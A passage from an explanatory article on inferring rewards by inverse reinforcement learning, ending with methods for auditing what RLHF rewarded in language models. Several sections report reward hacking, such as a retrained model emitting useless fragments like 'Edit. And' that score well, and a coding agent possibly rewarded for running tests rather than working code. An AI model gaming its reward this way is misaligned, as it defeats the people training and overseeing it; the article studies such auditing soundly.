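| Discount factor 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 3.3° | 17 |
| Each press has the opposite effect 1 per cent of the time | 0.6° | 100 |

All four environments satisfy the rank condition. But sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so the last environment would need about 10,000 times as many as the first for the same precision.

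Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward transfers to any dynamics if at least two demonstrators face sufficiently different dynamics and the reward explains each demonstrator's behavior closely enough. With one demonstrator, their guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics.

Economists face the same problem when they infer a company's payoffs, their term for rewards, from its decisions. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider a company whose profit depends on a rival. Suppose it earns 3 when the rival stays out of a market and 1 when the rival enters. If the rival enters half the time, the company earns 2 on average, so it behaves like one that earns 2 whatever the rival does. If the rival starts entering 80 per cent of the time, the average falls to 1.4 for a company whose profit depends on the rival but stays at 2 for one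 whose profit doesn't, so the two explanations lead to different predictions.

Changes in the rival's behaviour can't replace changes in the dynamics, because shaping remains undetectable as long as the dynamics stay the same. Nor can new dynamics reveal a payoff that averages out over the rival's actions. For a payoff that can take any form, with M market states and B possible combinations of rival actions, Liu and Lin show that an investigator needs at least two sets of dynamics and

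(MB − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up,

different patterns of rival behaviour. With ten market states and two rivals that each enter or stay out, B is 4 and the number is five.

These patterns also have to differ enough. Entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy a rank condition, but Liu and Lin note that identifying a payoff is not the same as measuring it. If the variation in one rival's behaviour is ten times smaller, the investigator needs about 100 times as much data. For a payoff that depends jointly on what two rivals do, the investigator needs about 10,000 times as much.

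Data on US airlines illustrate the difficulty. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 route-quarters that Liu and Lin examined, so its behaviour varied little. Even the best-measured effect of the rival on payoffs had an uncertainty interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour.

### Choosing informative environments

An experimenter who can build environments freely needs only a few of them. Amin and Singh study the case where the demonstrator acts optimally, its reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter can set any dynamics.

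The experimenter first looks for the best state by pairing states up. In each pair, the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other one, so its choice shows which state it prefers. One environment can contain all the pairs, and each round eliminates half the states. The experimenter finds the worst state the same way.

The experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying in a given state forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0, and the given state 0.3. The agent takes a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the best state, refuses one with a 25 per cent chance, and takes one with a 37.5 per cent chance. These choices show that the state is worth between 0.25 and 0.375, and each further gamble halves this range. One environment can offer a gamble in every state, so about 21 environments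 are enough for 100 states and a precision of 0.01: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that such control is unrealistic. When the choice of environments is limited, they propose a greedy rule in which the experimenter always chooses the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate rewards. They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. The best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one cell. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules.

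*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the active choice of environments to noisy demonstrators and limited data. The method first observes the demonstrator in each available environment, then picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. For example, if earlier runs have established the value of one goal but not of another, the method chooses a maze where a small change in the second goal's value would noticeably change the route.

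They prove that, after the warm-up, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In other environments, there can be an additional error that no amount of data from the available ones removes.

In simulations with 20 states and five actions, rewards were inferred from 100 demonstrations and tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of training environments differed by about the same amount, while in the "unevenly different" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

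| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helps most when some of the available environments are nearly identical and others differ more, because taking each environment in turn then uses many demonstrations on near-duplicates. The last two rows show that rewards inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a simple copy of the behaviour, although transfer is the usual reason for inferring a reward.

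On a set of 100 mazes, active choice without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100, but the proof does not cover this version. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. A noisy demonstrator wanders evenly through such a maze, which shows that the cells it can reach all have the same reward.

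The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the demonstrator's noise level. Villin and colleagues show that if the noise level or another part of the behavioural model is wrong, the results still hold, but with an extra error that grows with the demonstrator's suboptimality under the assumed model. They have tested the method only in small environments whose states they can list.

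An investigator with a short list of candidate rewards may not need to infer the whole reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of questions that would show whether an agent's behaviour matches a person's values. They compare this to a driving test, which checks a driver in only a few situations. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

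The same idea can help choose between inferred rewards. The investigator trains a second learner on each candidate in many simulated environments and looks for situations where the learners act differently. Only those situations are worth showing to the demonstrator. If A and C are the only candidates, one press with the buttons swapped is enough to tell them apart, provided the demonstrator is optimal and knows the new controls. The answer applies to corridors of any length. If neither candidate is correct, the test may still favour one of them.

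### When new demonstrations are unavailable or misleading

Observing the demonstrator in a new environment is often impossible. Someone predicting car sales in Denmark under a low tax can't first observe buyers under that tax, because the prediction is meant to inform the decision to introduce it. In other cases, the new environment may be dangerous or expensive, or the demonstrator may no longer be available. Villin and colleagues have in mind settings such as robotics laboratories, where changing an object's friction or mass is easy but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

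Natural changes can sometimes replace experiments. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single demonstrator as its environment changes over time, as happens in financial markets. The demonstrator must have time to adapt to each change, and its reward must stay the same. Liu and Lin also assume that payoffs stay the same, and they warn that differences between markets or periods do not automatically help to identify the payoffs.

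If the demonstrator wants different things in the two environments, the investigator may infer a reward the demonstrator never had. Suppose the demonstrator wants to reach the exit on Monday and the far wall on Tuesday, and someone swaps the buttons overnight. It presses right on both days. An investigator who assumes a constant reward will conclude that the demonstrator dislikes the left button, and C will fit all the observations.

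More data from the same two days would not reveal the mistake. A noisy demonstrator's choices in four cells on two days supply eight numbers, and the corridor has eight unknown rewards, so every pair of noisy policies has a table of rewards that fits it exactly. With more than two actions, the observations outnumber the unknown rewards, so it is possible that no table fits them, which would show that the assumptions are wrong.

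The investigator can also hold back a third environment for testing. After inferring a reward from the first two, he trains a second learner on that reward in the third environment and compares its behaviour with the demonstrator's. In the example, he could move the exit to cell 1 and restore the original buttons. A learner trained on C would still press right, so if the demonstrator turned round and walked to the new exit, C would be wrong. But the investigator can't tell from a failed prediction alone whether the demonstrator's wants changed or the behavioural model was wrong from the start.

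## Applying the test to language models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text, then often adjust its answers by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to people's judgements scores each answer. Outsiders can read the answers but rarely see the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews work on aligning language models from the viewpoint of IRL. An auditor can treat the finished model as a demonstrator and use IRL to infer what its training rewarded. To run the retraining test, the auditor trains the pre-RLHF model on the inferred reward and checks whether the result resembles the finished model.

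This second learner can already write fluent text, so the inferred reward only has to reproduce the changes RLHF made. The demonstrator is also unusually easy to study, because an auditor can give it any prompt thousands of times and, with access to its weights, compute the probability of any answer.

### One prompt, one answer

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats a conversation as a Markov decision process with a single step, where the state is the prompt p and the action is the whole answer o. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the model before RLHF (the baseline) and one from the model after it.

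When a run has only one step, the investigator has no dynamics or discount factor to get wrong. The potential Φ is 0 at the end of the run, so potential shaping adds the same number, −Φ(p), to the reward for every answer to a prompt p.

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference:

E[R(p, o)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the model π gives, and β sets how much the divergence costs. Without the penalty, the model could end up giving the single highest-scoring answer every time. The policy that maximises the whole expression is

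π(o|p) = π_ref(o|p) exp(R(p, o)/β) / Z(p)

where Z(p) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the entropy-regularised demonstrator again, except that it pays for departing from the reference and not for being predictable.

Suppose a rude prompt has three possible answers, the true reward is −0.179 for an insult and 0 for the other two, and β is 0.1. Training then divides the insult's probability by about 6, since exp(−0.179/0.1) is about 1/6, and rescales all three probabilities so that they sum to 1.

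| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | 0.1 × log(after/before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite reply | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| Change of subject | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.018 |
| Insult | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.161 |

The last column differs from the true reward only by a constant of 0.018.

### The log-ratio reward

The last column is an example of the log-ratio reward, the counterpart of the log-policy reward for a learner with a reference model. For a trained model π_E it is

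R(p, o) = β log[π_E(o|p) / π_ref(o|p)] + c(p)

where c(p) can be any number for each prompt. If we put this reward into the training objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

c(p) − β KL(π ‖ π_E)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are the same, so the maximum is at π = π_E. Training on the log-ratio reward with the same β and reference therefore reproduces the trained model exactly.

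If the original training reached its optimum, the log-ratio reward equals the true reward up to a constant per prompt, so the ambiguity class is much smaller than in the corridor. But the formula applies to any π_E that gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference. The log-ratio reward therefore exists and passes the retraining test even if the developers stopped RLHF halfway, or trained the model to copy human answers without any reward.

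An inferred reward can give the right scores without showing the reasons for them. The insult in the example might score badly because it is hostile, contains a swear word or is short. These three explanations can produce identical scores for this prompt and different ones for others. Passing the test therefore shows that the inferred reward captured the change in behaviour, but not why the training made that change.

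The test also depends on the penalty β. An investigator who retrains on the correct reward with a penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.1 gets probabilities of 0.62, 0.37 and 0.007, so the model gives the insult about a sixth as often as the demonstrator does. The stronger effect would come from the choice of penalty, not from an error in the reward.

### Inferring a range of rewards

Bou and colleagues start by inferring a probability distribution over rewards, which makes the ambiguity visible. Their reward is linear: R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of features and θ gives each feature a weight. The features are the language model's own internal representation of the text, averaged over its length and then frozen. Before seeing data, they give every weight a normal distribution centred on zero. They then update these distributions with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that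 the later model's answer o⁺ beats the baseline's answer o⁻ at

P(o⁺ beats o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

where α is a fixed constant. The result, called the posterior, gives high probability to rewards that explain the pairs well.

An answer "wins" in these pairs because it came from the later model, not because anyone judged it better. In the example, a pair with a polite reply from the trained model and an insult from the baseline has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The reverse pair has probability 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. The polite reply wins six times as often, so the best-fitting rewards differ by log 6, divided by α. Log 6 is also the difference between the two answers' log ratios. In general, if R could be any function of prompt and answer, the best fit would be the log-ratio reward on a different scale.

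The method therefore estimates the log-ratio reward as closely as its features allow. Passing the retraining test is not automatic, because the reward is linear and a single set of weights cannot store a separate number for every answer. A pass shows that a weighted sum of these features is enough to produce the change. However, the features are dense internal states, so the weights have no labels such as "hostility" or "swearing".

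The main experiments use six models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Bou and colleagues trained each model to produce less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then inferred the reward from continuations of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They later added a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a second task, helpfulness. The table gives results for the inferred rewards. The area under the curve is the chance that the inferred reward is higher for a random good text than for a random bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

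| Task and model | Pairs ordered correctly | Area under the curve, single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1 billion | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Toxicity, 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness, 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness, 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.70 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent on pairs is hard to interpret because most answers are already harmless before training, so many pairs contain two answers with the same true reward. In the example with three answers, even ranking pairs by the true reward gives an accuracy of only 58 per cent if ties count as half correct.

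Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, show the ambiguity in a different way. They fitted a reward over 60 rounds of training and kept the version from each round. Eight versions classified toxic sentences about equally well but gave very different scores. Some penalized toxic sentences heavily, while others gave large bonuses to harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference, and a user could choose among or average them.

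Some of that variety may have no consequences. A reward of −10 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text differs only by a constant from a reward of 0 for toxic text and 10 for harmless text, so with the same β both lead to the same trained model. A user therefore has no reason to choose between them by how strict they look.

### Does updating in rounds remove ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues split their pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances and is lower when the posterior is narrower. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds. They conclude that updating in rounds effectively eliminates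 the ambiguity, although the two methods were about equally accurate (76.0 per cent of pairs for the single round and 75.2 for five).

The appendix doesn't state how many pairs the single round used, and the interpretation depends on it. If it used one fifth of the data, the narrower posterior after five rounds may simply reflect five times as many pairs. If it used all of them, Bayes' rule predicts no difference, because the posterior after two batches of data is proportional to

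P(batch 2 | θ) × P(batch 1 | θ) × P(θ)

and the order and grouping of the factors don't matter. A difference would then have to come from the approximation. Each round runs for 3,000 optimisation steps, so five rounds may also have had five times as long to converge.

A more basic problem is that the approximation gives every weight its own variance and ignores correlations between weights, which is where much of the ambiguity lies. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, as "contains an insult" and "contains a swear word" might in a small dataset. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data fix the sum with a variance of 0.01, the exact posterior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.71. The best approximation without correlations gives 0.10, so both weights look well established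 even though the data don't determine whether the reward concerns insults or swearing. Splitting the data equally across five rounds gives the same 0.10 as using it all in one.

A narrow posterior can also be wrong. If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, more data concentrate the posterior on the best available approximation. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive for complex behaviour and that weak features can hide the structure of the task, and they propose richer reward functions and features as future work.

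### Checking where the inferred reward is uncertain

The second stage of the audit assesses how far to trust the posterior on a particular text. Bou and colleagues divide the uncertainty of a prediction into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Suppose half the plausible rewards give a text a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable and the other half give it 10 per cent. The average prediction is 50 per cent, but more data about the reward could resolve this uncertainty, which is epistemic. If all the plausible rewards give the text a 50 per cent chance, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more data about the reward won't help because the text itself is borderline.

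In one test, irrelevant keywords were inserted into some prompts, and three scores were used to detect which outputs came from those prompts. The toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.55 to 0.58. The average inferred reward reached 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of the reward across the posterior reached 0.86 to 0.88. An auditor who reads only the toxicity scores would therefore miss unusual inputs that can be detected from the posterior.

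The variance of the reward mainly detects unusual text. For a linear reward with independent weights, it equals Σ φ_j² σ_j², where σ_j² is the variance of weight j. Bou and colleagues standardise the features, so each φ_j measures how far the text is from average on that feature, and the variance is a weighted distance from the average training text. They report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and another such distance, and take it as evidence that the model recognises unfamiliar inputs, but much of that correlation follows from the formula. High variance is still a useful warning, since a reward is less reliable far from its training data, but it can't detect a mistake about ordinary text, such as confusing swearing with hostility when the two always occur together.

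### Retraining the baseline model

In the third stage, Bou and colleagues train the baseline model on the average of the posterior, using the same algorithm as the original RLHF. They compare its average reward, its divergence from the baseline and its share of toxic continuations with those of a model trained on the true reward. If the curves match, they count the audit as successful. They describe this stage as optional because the first two need no retraining.

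The baselines produced toxic continuations for about 12 to 26 per cent of a set of high-risk prompts. After the original training, most models did so for 2 per cent or less. Averaged over five runs, training on the reward from rounds 2 to 5 reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. Training on the reward from round 1 was unstable and ended with higher toxicity.

The round-1 model also showed reward hacking. After 100 epochs of training, it continued one prompt with "Edit. And" and another with "Mcument?)". These fragments contain no toxic words but are useless as answers. From round 2 on, the model wrote fluent continuations. Bou and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that reducing the ambiguity produces a better reward.

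More data could explain the same improvement, because the round-2 posterior was fitted to twice as many pairs as the round-1 posterior. Retraining on a reward fitted to all the pairs in a single batch, with as many optimisation steps as the five rounds together, would separate the two explanations. Whatever its cause, the round-1 failure is a good argument for retraining, because the learner found text that scored well under the reward but that neither the baseline nor the trained model would normally write, just as the Atari agents found loopholes in frozen reward models.

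Joselowitz and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They also tried the method after a poor round of RLHF that had hardly changed the model. The table shows the share of prompts that led to toxic text. Entries with a range are averages over 15 seeds.

| Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF on the true reward | Retrained, inferred after good RLHF | Retrained, inferred after poor RLHF |
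|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7 ± 0.4% | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 16.5 ± 3.2% |
| 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2 ± 1.2% | 22.3 ± 0.6% | 23.6 ± 0.5% |

The result for the smaller model is more informative, because RLHF roughly halved its toxicity and retraining with the inferred reward did the same. RLHF lowered the larger model's toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so a reward that had no effect would have come almost as close to the target as the inferred reward did.

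The last column shows a different failure. If RLHF hardly changes a model, the log ratio is close to zero for every answer, and a faithful inferred reward should leave the baseline unchanged. For the smaller model, training on the inferred reward made toxicity worse, so the retraining test correctly detected a bad inference. The reward's average scores for toxic and harmless sentences were about 406 and 407, so it barely separated them, and training amplified whatever small differences it contained.

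Joselowitz and colleagues may not have recovered the language model's own reward. Their method requires harmless answers from the trained model and toxic ones from the baseline. But their description of the training data suggests that, in the main experiment, they fitted the reward to 1,500 online comments already labelled for toxicity. If so, the information about toxicity came from the labels, and the reward would penalise toxic text even if the language model had not been trained to avoid it. The retraining results would then show that a classifier trained on labels works as a reward, which is a weaker finding than recovering a model's hidden objective.

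A smaller demonstration in the same study partly avoids this problem. The model completed sentences such as "The neighbour is ..." with an adjective, and after RLHF it used a harmless one in 499 of 500 cases. Joselowitz and colleagues then inferred a reward from these harmless outputs and the earlier model's toxic outputs. The inferred reward had a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 75 per cent. However, sorting the outputs into harmless and toxic still specifies in advance which property the method should find.

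### Giving more weight to difficult pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. An ordinary margin method trains the reward to score the trained model's answer at least M higher than the baseline's. Their failure-aware method uses a larger margin for the difficult pairs and adds a second reward component trained only on those pairs. Training starts with the clearest errors and moves on to subtler ones.

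They prove that the larger margin leaves fewer rewards that satisfy all the constraints, and conclude that the method makes the reward less ambiguous. The proof is correct, but for linear rewards the larger margin only restricts their scale. Suppose the ordinary margin is 0.8 and the stricter one is 1.6. A reward that separates a difficult pair by 1 satisfies the first and violates the second. Doubling all its weights gives a reward that satisfies both and ranks every answer in the same order. Every reward that meets the ordinary margin can be scaled up in this way, so the stricter margin doesn't rule out any ranking that the ordinary one allows. Any real gain has to come from how the method behaves when no reward fits all the pairs, which is the usual case with language.

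Patel and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 pairs for each of several models with 135 million to 410 million parameters. On 10,000 human-written comments, the failure-aware reward was right about 1,001 that the standard reward got wrong, and the reverse was true for 457, so the failure-aware reward was 5.4 percentage points more accurate. They then retrained a model with 360 million parameters using each type of reward. About 6 per cent of its outputs were toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9 per cent with a standard inferred reward and 4 per cent with the true reward.

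The distances between the inferred and true rewards are less favourable. Patel and colleagues measured these distances with a version of STARC, where 0 means the rewards are the same up to shift and scale.

| Method | Area under the curve | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, true labels identify failures | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
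| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, true labels identify failures | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, no labels | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, no labels | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

In their discussion, Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels comes closest to the true reward, but in their table it is the furthest away. They also report less variation between runs, but the distances vary more for all four failure-aware versions than for the standard ones. An outside auditor would have to use a version without labels. On these figures, that version is better at telling toxic text from harmless text but less accurate about how much the true reward penalises each text.

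Patel and colleagues don't say which failure-aware version supplied the reward for the retraining comparison. This matters because if that reward was further from the truth and still retrained better, it would show directly that success in retraining is a poor measure of accuracy. They acknowledge that an uncertain pair may be ambiguous rather than an error, and that their data cover only toxicity, so the inferred reward can miss other preferences the model learned.

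### What an auditor could compare instead

The true reward is known in all three studies, and Bou and colleagues use it to decide whether the audit has succeeded. An outside auditor doesn't have the true reward, but can compare the retrained model directly with the finished one. The share of toxic answers is too coarse a measure for this comparison. In the example with three answers, the finished model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. A retrained model with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 insults people just as often but rarely changes the subject. An auditor would detect this difference by measuring how well the retrained model predicts the finished model's answers to held-out prompts.

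A company could also apply the whole procedure to its own models, whose rewards it knows, and record how often the inferred rewards that pass the test are accurate. As with other uses of known rewards, the results would apply only to models with similar training.

To find out why training changed the model, the auditor needs prompts for which the candidate explanations predict different responses. Suppose one candidate penalises swear words and another penalises hostility. A learner trained on the first may write polite contempt, and one trained on the second may quote a swear word when a user asks what it means. Giving the audited model such prompts is like swapping the buttons in the corridor, and it is much easier than getting new demonstrations from a ship's captain or a car buyer. The inserted keywords in the Alignment Auditor come close to this, although Bou and colleagues used them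 to measure uncertainty, not to choose between explanations.

The published retraining results cover small models and narrow tasks. Bou and colleagues inferred rewards for the 8-billion-parameter model and for helpfulness, but their retraining results concern toxicity, and the sample texts come from the 1-billion-parameter model. Their stated limitations include the small and medium scale of the models and the use of a classifier instead of human judgement. Patel and colleagues say that testing models with more than 70 billion parameters is a necessary next step. In their experiments, accuracy improved up to 360 million parameters but fell slightly at 410 million, so they do not extrapolate to larger models.

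Toxicity is also an easy case because a classifier can score it from a short piece of text without the prompt. A reward for honesty would have to depend on what the user asked and on what is true, but the linear rewards in these studies are computed from the answer alone.

### Answers that take many steps

The one-step model is unsuitable for finding which parts of an answer earned the reward. Joselowitz and colleagues instead treat each partial text as a state and each token as an action. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of their log ratios. An investigator can therefore give the log-ratio reward all at once at the end or in parts after each token. Without discounting, the same model is optimal under both schemes.

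A learner can usually learn faster from a reward given in instalments than from one given only for complete answers. A speed test would therefore tend to favour the instalments even if the original training scored only complete answers, just as it favours reward B over reward A in the corridor.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers a reward for each step of an argument from an expert's written reasoning and uses it to train a model. The experiments cover school mathematics, general knowledge and medical questions. Feedback on each step helps training regardless of its source. But an auditor would need further evidence to tell whether the expert valued a particular step or only the correct answer it led to.

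Agents that use tools bring back the remaining problems of ordinary IRL. When a model runs a program, searches a website or edits a file, its environment responds, so the investigator again has to know the dynamics and how the agent weighs later rewards. For example, a programming agent that runs the tests after every change may have working code as its goal, or its training may have rewarded running tests as such. Both explanations fit its behaviour in a project with good tests. An auditor could give it a project where the tests are known to be broken and see whether it looks for another way to check the code.
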